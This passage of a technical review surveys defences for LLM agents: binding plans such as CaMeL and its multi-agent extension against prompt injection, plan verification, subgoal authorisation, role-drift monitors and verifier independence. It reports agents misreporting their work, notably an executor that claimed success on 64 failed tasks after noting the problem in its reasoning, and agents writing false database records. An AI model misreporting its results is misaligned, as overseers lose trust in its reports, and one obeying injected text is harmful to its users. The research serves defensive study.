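Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark on managing industrial equipment, in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialists. When every agent ran CaMeL, task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the agents had committed to a program before seeing any data. Sometimes only a tool's result revealed that the task needed another step, and the program did not include it.

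The problem is worse for agents that use a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, because the planner has to allow for pop-ups, menus and error messages that it can't see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this work with a planning method called NOVA. At each stage, the program calls a vision model to describe the screen. A language model then judges whether the description matches a condition that the planner predicted, such as a visible cookie banner, and the interpreter takes the matching branch. The planner's instructions include ready-made routines for common events like these banners.

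The table compares plans for computer use with average plans for AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks done with ordinary software tools.

| | AgentDojo | Computer use, basic prompt | Computer use, NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

NOVA plans contain about eight times as many calls as AgentDojo plans and eleven times as many branches. Roughly half of the nodes in a plan are fallbacks that do not run, but the extra branches improve results. Out of 60 tasks, NOVA succeeded within three attempts on 35, compared with 11 for the basic prompt.

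Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. The figure comes from 109 tasks. Judging by the totals, these appear to be the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved when it could react freely to the screen. With a fixed plan, it solved 62 of them within five attempts but only 31, or 28%, on the first. Extra attempts help only if the agent can undo the failed ones, as with the search executor that Oota and colleagues tested.

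The reported gain for smaller models also depends on repeated attempts. UI-TARS, a small open model, solved 24.4% of OSWorld's 369 tasks working freely. When a separate frontier model wrote the plans, UI-TARS solved 29.0% within three attempts, but only about 22% on the first. All three figures include 30 tasks that the benchmark counts as solved by default.

The planner mattered more than the model operating the computer. On the 60-task set, three quite different models for reading and operating the screen succeeded on between 65% and 68% of tasks within five attempts. When the researchers varied the planner on 17 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded on the most, 12, followed by Grok-4 with 10. Stronger planners could therefore further reduce the disadvantage of fixed plans.

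Foerster and colleagues also tested Fides, a related system that calls its planner before every action but hides what tools return. It did about as well as CaMeL over five attempts, but its token overhead was 29.6 times the unprotected agent's usage, compared with 1.9 times for CaMeL, because the planner rereads the history at every step.

### Extending the guarantee to several agents

A team of agents can lose control-flow integrity even if every member has it. Suppose a coordinator asks a search agent for flights, then sends a booking agent the message "Buy this flight" followed by the search result. The coordinator treats the result as untrusted data, but the booking agent receives the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model reads the untrusted text and may base its plan on it.

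Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general for teams in which one agent calls another as a tool. They assume that an agent can use any tool it has and put the result into a later call. Under this assumption, any such team with at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity for some request.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts:

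```
booking_agent(
    message="Buy the flight stored in 'pick'.",
    variables={"pick": pick}
)
```

The booking agent's planning model reads only `message`. The agent's program can fetch the value of `pick` when it runs, but the planning model never receives that value. The interpreter enforces this split by rejecting any `message` that depends on a tool's output, and it keeps the labels on values as they pass between agents. Inserting each agent's program where another agent calls it then gives a single plan for the whole team, based on the original request.

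In tests with 949 attempted prompt injections per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average with no protection, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Splitting the messages lowered task success only slightly more than CaMeL already had. On AssetOpsBench, the further drop was 3.2 points on average and less than one point for the two strongest models. The guarantee covers only teams arranged as a tree, where each agent takes instructions from a single parent. Agents that exchange messages as equals or share a memory would need further rules.

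### Checking a plan before it runs

An interpreter that follows a plan exactly will also repeat its mistakes exactly, so some systems check the plan first. CaMeLoT, the extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the planner's program into a finite map of the paths it could take. It then uses a model checker, a program that examines every path, to look for violations of stated rules. A developer could require the agent to buy the ticket before it cancels the hotel:

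$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{call\_cancel\_night} \Rightarrow \text{buy\_ticket\_called})$$

**A** means on every path and **G** means at every point. The rule excludes the simultaneous calls that LLMCompiler's graph allowed. If a plan breaks the rule, the checker returns a path that breaks it, and the planner tries to repair the plan before any tool runs. But the rule refers to calling the purchase tool, so it wouldn't detect a purchase that failed.

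*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of check with enforcement during the run. Its planner writes a set of states, the tool calls allowed in each state, and the conditions for moving between them. A theorem prover checks that every tool call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the policy. In one example, an airline's policy allows a cancellation within 24 hours of booking, but only if the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip. A plan that checks the booking time but not whether the passenger has flown fails verification.

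Soteria can then enforce the plan in a strict mode. The executor is still a language model that proposes each call, but the program blocks any call the plan does not allow in the current state and lists the available ones for the executor. Only fully verified plans can run this way. If a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, strict mode blocks the lookup when the plan is at the cancellation step, even though the lookup is harmless.

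The published results come from a more permissive mode. The executor receives the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as steps are completed, and it may choose any tool. A monitor blocks calls that would break a rule, so the executor must obey the rules but can depart from the plan. On 207 tasks across three benchmarks, none of the four models broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% for the best competing method, and 90.4% of the retail tasks, compared with 46.5%.

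The absence of violations is nearly guaranteed because the monitor enforces the same rules the researchers used for scoring. They also corrected and added some rules while auditing the results. The success rates are more informative. A breakdown of the airline tasks shows which parts helped by giving the percentage completed without breaking a rule as He and colleagues added each part.

| Set-up | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
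|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44 | 32 |
| Verification added | 46 | 32 |
| Reusable sub-plans added | 50 | 38 |
| Monitor added | 60 | 62 |

The monitor made the largest difference to success, and verification alone made almost none. With Gemini, the monitor stopped the agent from breaking rules along the way but didn't raise the share of tasks completed, which was already 62%. Sub-plans made plans much more likely to pass verification (65 of 68 passed with them, compared with 38 of 60 without).

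Enforcement sometimes prevented the agent from finishing. Without enforcement, Opus completed 30.2% of tasks on Toolathlon, a set of long tasks with files and documents, but only 11.6% without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%. Soteria's lead over competing methods may also be small for weaker models. In five repeated runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4 mini and fewer planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8% and the closest competitor 48.0%, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

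### Letting the agent change a binding plan

CaMeL avoids unapproved re-planning by not changing its plan in response to what it finds, which seriously restricts it on long tasks. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes letting agents set new subgoals if a separate program authorises each one.

The user, or a trusted service acting for the user, first approves a contract. It lists the permitted sequences of actions, the resources the agent may use, the conditions that must never arise and what counts as finishing. When the agent proposes a subgoal, it has to submit it in the same structured form, because a written justification carries no weight. The checker's central condition is

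$$K_{\text{new}} \subseteq K_{\text{parent}} \cap t^{-1}L,$$

where $K_{\text{new}}$ is the set of action sequences possible under the new subgoal, $K_{\text{parent}}$ is what the parent goal still allows, $L$ is the set of sequences in the contract, and $t^{-1}L$ contains those that may still follow the actions $t$ already taken. The new subgoal can narrow the agent's options but never widen them. It also can't use additional resources or substitute an easier definition of success.

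Suppose the traveller's contract allows the agent to buy one seat for up to $400 and then cancel the hotel night. When the 7 a.m. flight sells out, the agent proposes buying the 1 p.m. seat for $385, and the checker allows it. A proposal to take the $120 train fails because the contract doesn't include a train purchase. A proposal to cancel the room before buying the seat also fails, because the contract allows the cancellation only after the purchase. A list of allowed tools wouldn't catch the early cancellation, since it doesn't track what the agent has already done.

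The program checks again immediately before each action that affects the outside world. If the policy or a relevant fact has changed since the authorisation, the agent must get a new authorisation. If the checker can't reach a decision, the action doesn't go ahead. Every decision goes into a linked record, so any accepted change of subgoal is always announced.

Zhu and Wang tested the system on 48 pairs of cases. In each pair, one version of the agent's work stayed within the contract and the other drifted outside it. The system completed all 48 acceptable versions and stopped all 48 drifting versions, denying 43 and requiring a new authorisation in 5. A simple list of allowed actions let 33 of the drifting versions reach a forbidden state. A stronger method, which checked whole sequences of actions, prevented every forbidden state but let through 11 cases that used unauthorised resources,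 relied on outdated permission or lacked the evidence needed to combine subgoals.

The researchers built these cases themselves and ran them without a language model. The results are good evidence that the checker applies its rules correctly. They don't show how often a real agent would need to make a sensible change that its contract doesn't cover, or how much work it would take to write contracts for ordinary requests.

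### What a binding plan leaves open

In the CaMeL program for the flight task, the line `buy_ticket(pick.number)` is fixed, but the second model chooses the flight. Control-flow integrity guarantees that a purchase happens only where the plan has one, but it does not restrict what the agent buys. CaMeL's rules can restrict some values, for example by refusing a new password that did not come from the user. Such rules are harder to write for computer use, where a purchase is a click like any other, as it was for Plan-and-Act's executor.

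A value can also be wrong without anyone noticing. In several runs on AssetOpsBench, a specialist agent couldn't find data for the requested equipment or dates and returned data for something similar instead. The coordinator's program had no check for this and continued. A flight search that returned Thursday's seats instead of Wednesday's could go unnoticed in the same way.

Data from outside also determines which branch the program takes. In the flight program, the agent buys a ticket or notifies the traveller depending on the fares, as planned. In a program with 40 branches, however, knowing that the agent stayed within its plan tells us much less about what it did. Attackers may also be able to influence these values and choices without breaking control-flow integrity.

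The plan itself may be wrong. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner, 22 failed under both CaMeL and CaMeLoT because the program didn't do what the user had asked. A stronger planner would probably make fewer such mistakes. The flight program above also contains a mistake of this kind. If the search returned a seat on Tuesday evening for $390 and the hotel still offered refunds, the interpreter would follow the plan exactly, buying the seat and then cancelling the room that the traveller now needed.

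### Binding and advisory plans against the four tests

The table applies the four tests of a stage boundary to the handoff from planning to execution, with Plan-and-Act as the advisory example.

| Test | Plan-and-Act | CaMeL | Soteria, strict mode | Subgoal authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate record | Yes | Yes, but may not name the flight | Yes, but may not name the flight | Yes, for every subgoal |
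| Executor can't redo the decision | No | Steps are fixed; values are not | Available tools are fixed in each state | Changes must fit the contract |
| Changes are visible | Only the planner's | The plan doesn't change during the run | The program blocks unplanned calls | Yes |
| A person can stop the process | Not built in | Not built in | Not built in | The user approves the contract, not each action |

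Binding plans do much better than advisory ones on the second and third tests. An executor in CaMeL can't skip or reorder steps, while Oota and colleagues found that advisory executors often did. But if the planner guesses wrong, for example about where a mug is, the bound executor can't work around the mistake unless the planner wrote a branch for that case.

None of the systems requires a person's approval before each purchase, but CaMeL makes a pause easy to add. When the interpreter is ready to run the purchase call, the call has a recognisable name and the price is already in a variable. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend stopping for approval before financial transactions and other irreversible actions. As with ReWOO, a pause before the program starts would come too early. In computer use, the traveller would also have to read a program of about 200 lines, much of which would never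 run.

Keeping a separate record of the decision conflicts with control-flow integrity. A planner that works only from the traveller's request can't name the flight, because it hasn't read the fares. If it reads the fares first, it can write "buy the 7 a.m. seat for $340", which a person can check and a program can enforce exactly, but the plan then depends on outside text.

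## Whether researcher, planner, executor and verifier agents keep to their roles

A plan that names a particular flight has to come from a component that knows the fares. A team of role-specialised agents can arrange this neatly. On the flight task, a researcher would read the airline's notice, the hotel's terms and the fares. A planner would compare the flights and choose one, an executor would buy the ticket and cancel the room, and a verifier would check the work. The first three roles cover the four stages in order, with the planner handling both analysis and decision selection. But naming an agent's role doesn't stop it from doing another agent's work, so the separation depends on how the developer implements the roles.

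### Four ways to make a role

The easiest way to assign roles is to prompt one copy of a model to act as the planner and another as the verifier, perhaps adding that the verifier must not plan. A model can depart from a prompted role as easily as from an advisory plan.

A developer can also fix the order in which agents send messages. MetaGPT (Hong and colleagues, 2023) simulates a software company in which a product manager, an architect and engineers each produce work for the next agent to use. Cemri, Pan and colleagues call it an assembly line in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). A fixed order ensures the planner's document exists before the executor starts. It doesn't control what an agent does during its turn, so an engineer can still redesign the software and an executor can buy a different flight.

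Restricting each agent's tools sets a firmer limit. If only the executor has the purchase tool, the planner can't buy a ticket, regardless of its prompt or the messages it gets from other agents.

The remaining method is to withhold information. Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe VeriMAP, a system whose executors never see the overall task. Its planner splits the task into subtasks and gives every input and output a fixed name. An executor receives one instruction and the results it needs from earlier subtasks. For the flight task, it might receive this:

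```
Instruction: Buy the flight in "chosen_flight".
Input:       {"chosen_flight": "Wednesday, 7 a.m.", "price": 340}
Output:      {"confirmation": ..., "price_paid": ...}
```

This executor is unlikely to pick the 1 p.m. flight, because nothing in its context mentions one. But it still has the authority to pick it. VeriMAP's executors are general-purpose agents that can call tools, so an executor with a flight search could find the alternatives itself. Withholding information also makes the executor less able to respond when the plan fails. If the 7 a.m. seat sells out, an executor that doesn't know about the traveller's noon meeting can't tell that the 1 p.m. seat is useless.

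Under the four tests of a stage boundary, a prompt only names a boundary. A fixed order can provide the separate record the first test requires. Restricted tools can meet the second test, which concerns authority, if the program also checks what the agent enters into them. Withholding information from an agent makes an unauthorised choice less likely and works best alongside restricted tools. None of the four methods gives a person a chance to stop the process.

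### How agent teams fail

Cemri and colleagues listed 14 ways that agent teams fail and used a language model to label these failures in 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks. The model's labels agreed well with human labels (kappa = 0.77).

| Type of failure | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|
| An agent disobeys its role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (six types) | About 32% |
| The team stops too early | 6.2% |
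| Verification is missing or incomplete | 8.2% |
| Verification is incorrect | 9.1% |

The last three rows make up the verification category, about 23.5% of the total. Most failures outside the table concern how a system is set up or follows its instructions, such as repeating steps or losing the conversation history.

Disobeyed roles look like a minor problem by this count, at 1.5% of failures. But that is a share of failures, not of runs, so it doesn't show that agents kept to their roles 98.5% of the time. In one example from ChatDev, another simulated software company, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes acted as the chief executive.

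The categories also separate behaviours that all bear on whether agents keep to their roles. Suppose the planner ignores the researcher's fares and relies on prices from its training data. It has replaced the researcher's work with its own, but this falls under a separate entry, ignoring another agent's input, which counts as misalignment. The 32% is therefore more informative about whether handoffs work than the 1.5%.

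A comparison of MetaGPT with ChatDev offers some support for fixed procedures. MetaGPT had fewer failures involving roles and coordination, but about 1.56 times as many verification failures. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the order of messages may not be the cause. Still, the result suggests that a mistake can pass through every step of an orderly sequence of handoffs if nobody checks the work properly.

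### Checking each message against a role

Role drift occurs when an agent performs a teammate's function. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, define it more formally as a single-turn breach of an agent's role contract, which lists what the role requires and prohibits. In one of their examples, a verifier starts to plan the work. In another, an executor announces that it will mark a request as approved, although approval is not its job.

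Their system, Agent Trajectory Control, inspects each message before it enters the team's shared conversation. It calculates a drift score for agent $i$ at turn $t$:

$$E_{i,t} = \alpha D^{\text{out}}_{i,t} + \beta D^{\text{leak}}_{i,t} + \gamma D^{\text{ling}}_{i,t} + \delta D^{\text{logic}}_{i,t}$$

The first part is an encoder that turns the message and its context into a vector $z$. The second is a region of the vector space for each role, built from role descriptions and examples of good behaviour.

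- $D^{\text{out}} = \lVert (I-P_i)z \rVert^2$ measures how much of the message lies outside the agent's own role. $P_i$ is the projection onto that role's region.
- $D^{\text{leak}} = \lVert Q_i z \rVert^2$ measures how much of it lies inside the other agents' roles, where $Q_i$ is the projection onto their combined region.
- $D^{\text{ling}}$ adds up the kinds of speech act that the role doesn't permit, such as delegating or executing, weighted by a classifier's confidence that each is present.
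- $D^{\text{logic}}$ counts breaches of the contract, including required actions that the agent left out.

The four parts of the score have weights of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.75. In a pilot sample, turns that had drifted averaged 0.57, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.31 on these parts, which gives a score of $0.57 + 0.49 + 0.5 \times 0.36 + 0.75 \times 0.31 \approx 1.47$. Turns that stayed in role had an average score of 0.36.

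The first two parts tended to rise together (correlation 0.76). Maliha and colleagues infer that agents drift towards their teammates' roles and not just away from their own. Some of this correlation may come from the geometry, since a message that lies more outside one role has more that can fall inside the others.

The system then computes a target vector, the point nearest to $z$ within the agent's own role, with a penalty for overlap with other roles. A language model rewrites the message to match this target, and the system scores the new version. The calculation guarantees an improvement in the target vector but not in the rewritten text.

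Rewriting a message that oversteps an agent's role may leave much of the message's influence in place. One agent, whose job was to maintain the team's memory, wrote that the user should choose option B because it was cheaper. The corrected message recorded that option B had the lowest cost. This is an improvement because the decision now formally belongs to another agent, but that agent still receives a note highlighting the same option.

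The table shows the percentage of turns that stayed in role on tasks from EntCollabBench, a benchmark of office work.

| Team | Prompts alone | Fixed order | Message-level enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, one model family | 72.6 | 82.6 | 91.8 |
| Ten agents, five model families | 69.7 | 80.4 | 92.7 |
| Twelve agents, at least five model families | 67.4 | 78.2 | 93.5 |

With prompts alone, agents left their roles in more than a quarter of the turns Maliha and colleagues studied. This is compatible with the 1.5% in the earlier study by Cemri and colleagues, who counted failures by type, because Maliha and colleagues checked every turn for drift, whether or not it did any damage.

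The measure warrants caution because an automated judge decided whether each turn was in role. In the largest setting, a single agent working alone scored 65.8%, almost the same as the prompted team's 67.4%. Either the role prompts barely separated the agents, or the scores reflect something other than separation. It isn't obvious what keeping to a role means for an agent without teammates.

The drift score is even weaker evidence, because the method rewrites messages to reduce it. The average score was 0.11 with enforcement, compared with 0.29 for a fixed order.

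Task success is a more independent test. In the twelve-agent team, it rose from 59.2% with prompts alone to 66.8% with a fixed order and 76.4% with enforcement. Some of the gain may come from giving every message a second draft. When the researchers removed the term for an agent's own role but kept the other components, success was 68.2%, still nine points above prompts alone. Including that term added another eight points, which suggests that keeping agents in role helps.

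Maliha and colleagues also tried to provoke confusion by sending a correct result through an agent that had no authority to act on it. The twelve-agent team succeeded on 39.8% of these tasks with prompts alone, 55.2% with a fixed order and 68.4% with enforcement, so even enforcement failed on nearly a third of them.

### Roles backed by permissions

The tasks in that study come from EntCollabBench, a benchmark that enforces agents' roles through access controls as well as written instructions. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* and modeled it on a company, with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent has its own memory, a limited set of tools, and an identity token for each system it may use. The server rejects calls without a valid token, so the human resources agent cannot use a customer service tool even if it constructs a call to one.

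An agent has to send a request to a colleague to get work done in another department. The 300 tasks don't specify which departments to involve, so an agent may have to work out, for instance, that a software fault needs an incident record from IT, a change from a developer and a message to the customer.

The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62.0% of the tasks, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 52.7% and GPT-5.4 at 42.3%. Agents did much better when scored individually, often averaging above 80% for strong models. Yu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is coordination rather than tool use.

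The gap alone doesn't establish this, because a task succeeds only if every agent involved does its part. If four agents each succeed 85% of the time, independently of one another, all four will succeed only 52% of the time, even with perfect handoffs.

The records of individual runs are better evidence. Agents left out necessary requests, made them too early or passed on too little information. Some agents had to publish an article without receiving its text, or work on code without knowing which version to use. The knowledge-base agent had the lowest success rate among the operational roles, but it did considerably better when it started a task than when it came later in the chain.

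Permissions also didn't prevent mistakes within a role. When agents couldn't find a record they were supposed to update, often because they had searched with the wrong identifier, some created a new one. They had permission to create records, so the server accepted the call and added a false entry to the company's database.

Giving each agent a private memory changes which failures occur. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares failures in such teams with Cemri and colleagues' list of failures in teams that share a workspace. Some of the listed failures, such as a lost conversation history, have no counterpart when every agent keeps its own context. Others become more severe, including failing to ask for clarification and distorting the scope of a task. New failures appear too, such as when no teammate discovers that an agent has a useful ability.

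A developer could respond by having agents pass on more context, but their messages can also carry untrusted text and so compromise the team's control-flow integrity. Yu and colleagues also found that too much context can mislead the receiving agent.

Most of the boundaries in EntCollabBench separate departments rather than stages of automation. The human resources (HR) agent reads the files, interprets them, decides what to do and changes the record, all within its own permissions. Blocking every call between departments would not by itself make an HR decision wait for review.

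The three approval agents, for finance, legal and procurement, come closer to having a stage boundary. They can read documents and issue a decision but have no tools for changing the company's systems. In a travel team built this way, the planner could read fares and choose a flight but not buy it.

### The verifier's place in the team

A verifier gathers information, analyses it and makes a decision, but about the team's work rather than the traveller's problem, so it doesn't correspond to any of the four stages. It also isn't a checkpoint, because no person is involved. Its usefulness depends partly on timing. It can prevent a mistake if it compares the chosen flight with the $400 limit before the purchase, but if it checks the receipt afterwards, it can only report the mistake.

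Some pipelines leave the final check to the executor. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studies one such pipeline on 361 everyday computer tasks from OSWorld. A gate first inspects the computer with read-only tools and can refuse an impossible task. A planner then writes a list of milestones, and an executor works through them and declares success or failure. The gate, planner and executor all use qwen3.7-plus.

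The pipeline fully solved 290 tasks and failed on 71. In 64 of the failures, the executor ended by claiming success, and 61 of these claims mentioned no obstacle. Six of the other seven failed runs reached the step limit, and a content filter stopped the seventh. The executor made about 9,100 calls and never used its option to declare failure.

Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate deception, but the executor's reasoning often noted the problem. In one failed run it wrote, "I should declare the task as infeasible", and then reported that the task was done. Anyone who read only the final claims would have been misled about one time in five (64 of 331). The coding agents' final reports could mislead readers in a similar way, because they tended to match the plan when the work had departed from it.

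The gate did better than the executor with the same model, refusing 20 of 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. The two had different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a separate component with a narrow job and limited tools can detect problems that an executor does not report while working.

A separate verifier also needs the right evidence. When Kumar and colleagues had a language model judge single screenshots for signs that something had gone wrong, it did no better than chance. A confirmation page can look normal even if the ticket is for the wrong day.

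In one document-editing task, the executor correctly carried out a plan that contained wrong assumptions about the required style, and the result would have scored 0.29. With the right content, the same executor scored 0.99. A verifier that only compared the work with the plan would have approved both versions.

### Checks written by the planner

VeriMAP tries to give its verifier better evidence by having the planner write the checks in advance. For each subtask, the planner specifies what a good result must look like, either as Python code or as an instruction for a language model. The verifier receives only the executor's output and these checks. On the flight task, one check might be:

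```
assert output["price_paid"] <= 400
```

If any check fails, the executor receives the reason and tries again, up to three attempts in all. If the third attempt fails, the planner writes a new plan and the team starts over. This is fine for a mathematics problem, but a travel team that started over after buying a ticket could buy a second one. The developer would need to check a proposed purchase before the executor makes it.

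Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with two similar teams. One had no verifier, and the other had a general verifier that received the subtask's instructions and context and could use all the tools. All the planners used GPT-4.1, and the executors used the smaller GPT-4o mini. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | No verifier | General verifier | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
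| MultiHopRAG (questions that need several news articles) | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 78.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 |

The general verifier helped on four benchmarks but made no difference on the harder programs, where VeriMAP gained 12 points. Much of VeriMAP's lead comes from replanning. When limited to a single plan, it scored 31.1% on those programs and 32.0% on Olympiads. A failed check apparently gives the planner more useful information than a general verifier's comments do.

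The type of check also seems to matter. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the verifier ran about 14 Python checks per task and two or three in natural language. On MultiHopRAG, where VeriMAP barely beat the general verifier, it ran about seven natural-language checks per task and hardly any in Python. VeriMAP fell well behind on MultiHopRAG with other planners, scoring 55.8% against 65.8% when o3 was the planner and 64.6% against 79.0% when Claude Sonnet 4 was. Since one failed check is enough to reject an answer, a few badly worded checks could lower scores a lot, but Xu and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

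Specialised agents didn't always beat a single capable agent either. GPT-4.1 working alone in a ReAct loop scored 40.8% on Olympiads, almost the same as the VeriMAP team, although a cheaper model did most of the team's work.

*VReAct* (2026) describes a related design that runs lightweight checks in program code first and calls a language-model judge only when those checks are inconclusive. The design reports a failed step as a failure instead of replacing it with an easier one, because an agent that quietly lowers its goal may make up values. This would help prevent one kind of silent re-planning.

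The executor can't adapt checks written in advance to suit its result, but such checks make the verifier dependent on the planner. If the planner doesn't account for the fact that the hotel's refund period may have ended, it will probably omit both the step that looks up the terms and the check that would reveal the omission. The traveller could then lose the money even if the executor and verifier both do their jobs perfectly.

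### Verifiers that share the executor's errors

A verifier may also repeat the executor's mistake because both run on the same model. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average.

To test whether the models were simply too lenient, Jin and colleagues had each one judge wrong answers from all six models in a new session, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a model accepted an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was its own. A verifier therefore isn't independent just because it works in a new session and isn't told which model wrote the answer.

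Hiding the proposed answer didn't solve the problem, because a model answering the question afresh gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. More specific checks worked somewhat better. A model identified a small visual difference between two competing answers, and a fresh session then looked for that feature without knowing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the errors that the verifier had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the correct answers.

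Shared errors are especially harmful in a loop that relies on the verifier's feedback. After five rounds, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and the verifier had approved them. At most 5.9% had been corrected.

These were small models interpreting images, and a verifier in an agent team can often consult a better source than its own judgement. On the flight task, it could compare the flight number in the airline's booking record with the plan. The record would show which seat the executor had bought, even if the executor had misread the search results.

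Another option is to have a different model review the work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then ran 900 review sessions, some with the original model and others with GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The original model had an F1 score of 28.6% when it reviewed its work in a new session, which wasn't statistically significantly different from its 27.1% in the session where it had written the work. A single review by GPT-5.4 wasn't significantly better than the original model's review in a new session, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had no advantage.

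The benefit appeared when Song combined two reviews. A review by the original model in a new session and one by a different model, GPT-5.4, together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model in new sessions. The two models' findings overlapped less, so the second review added more. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability as a reviewer as much as from its being a different model.

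What a verifier reads can also affect its verdict. Song describes an earlier pilot in which a verifier and a director could see the conclusions of previous stages, and both simply confirmed them. This is a reason to hide the executor's claim of success from the verifier, but hiding the user's request is harder to justify. In the main experiment, hiding the request slightly raised the scores of the two Gemini models but not GPT-5.4's, and Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. A verifier on the flight task that didn't know about the $400 limit would have no reason to object to a $460 ticket.

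## What approving a plan covers

Developers can choose from four usual kinds of checkpoint, which match the handoffs between researcher, planner, executor and verifier only in part.

| Checkpoint | Research to plan | Plan to execution | Execution to verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval: the person accepts or edits the plan before the executor starts | No | Yes | No |
| Action confirmation: the agent asks before one action, such as a purchase | No | Only if the plan consists of that action; otherwise it falls inside execution | No |
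| Takeover: the person interrupts and does part of the work | Only by chance | Only by chance | Only by chance |
| Final review: the person checks the result | No | No | Yes, but after the purchase |

None of the four belongs to the handoff from research to plan. In the flight task, the traveller could see the fares at that handoff, before any component had chosen among them.

The checkpoints also vary with the role a product gives its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a "collaborator" who edits the plan and can take over at any time, and a "consultant" who comments on the plan but may have no way to take over. An "approver" can read the plan, but the agent doesn't ask for feedback on it and seeks sign-off only later, for consequential actions or when it gets stuck. So an agent may show its plan without asking anyone to approve it. *Externalization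 in LLM Agents* (2026) describes another common pattern, in which the agent works alone until it meets a warning sign, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence, which can happen at any point in the work.

### A plan approved before the search

Suppose the traveller accepts this plan before the agent has looked anything up:

1. Read the airline's notice and the hotel booking.
2. Search for replacement flights.
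3. Buy the best flight for at most $400.
4. Cancel the hotel night that the traveller will miss.

This time the search returns two seats on Wednesday at 7 a.m., one for $380 without a checked bag and one for $430 with a bag. The hotel will cancel the $150 night for a $60 fee.

| Later choice | Effect of the approval |
|---|---|
| Whether to buy the $430 seat | Settled: it is over the limit |
| Whether to cancel the room before buying a seat | Settled by the order of the steps |
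| Which websites to search, and what makes a flight "best" | Left to the executor |
| Whether to travel without a checked bag | Never contemplated |
| Whether to pay $60 to cancel the room | Never contemplated |
| Whether the hotel's fee counts towards the $400 | Never contemplated |

An executor that buys the $380 seat and pays the hotel's fee has followed the plan exactly, so there is no silent departure to detect. A program that enforced the plan would have made the same payments. The traveller may still arrive at the airport with a suitcase that the fare doesn't cover.

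Even the $400 limit can fail if each payment is checked separately. If the airline sells a bag separately for $50, the executor could buy the $380 seat and then the bag, spending $430 without any single payment exceeding $400. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call this kind of problem a cumulative authorization failure, because each step passes its check but the combination breaks the user's rule.

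Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, offer a test for when a request covers an action. Every request takes some claims for granted, and the agent may act only if it has dealt with each of them:

$$\text{for every claim } c:\quad W \subseteq c \quad\text{or}\quad \text{answered}(c) \quad\text{or}\quad \text{disclosed}(c)$$

$W$ is the set of situations that fit what the agent has observed, and $c$ is the set of situations in which the claim is true. The first condition holds if the claim is true in every situation that fits the agent's observations. The second holds if the agent asked about the claim and the user either decided it in favour of the action or authorised the action anyway. The third holds if the agent told the user about the claim while the action could still be undone.

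If the agent buys the $380 seat, it assumes that the traveller can do without a checked bag. The original booking may show whether the traveller had paid for one. If it doesn't, the agent has to ask, or buy a ticket that it can still cancel and tell the traveller about the bag at once. If the agent pays the hotel, it assumes that the traveller accepts the fee, which no search can establish. Zhao and colleagues cite a similar principle from American agency law, under which someone who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

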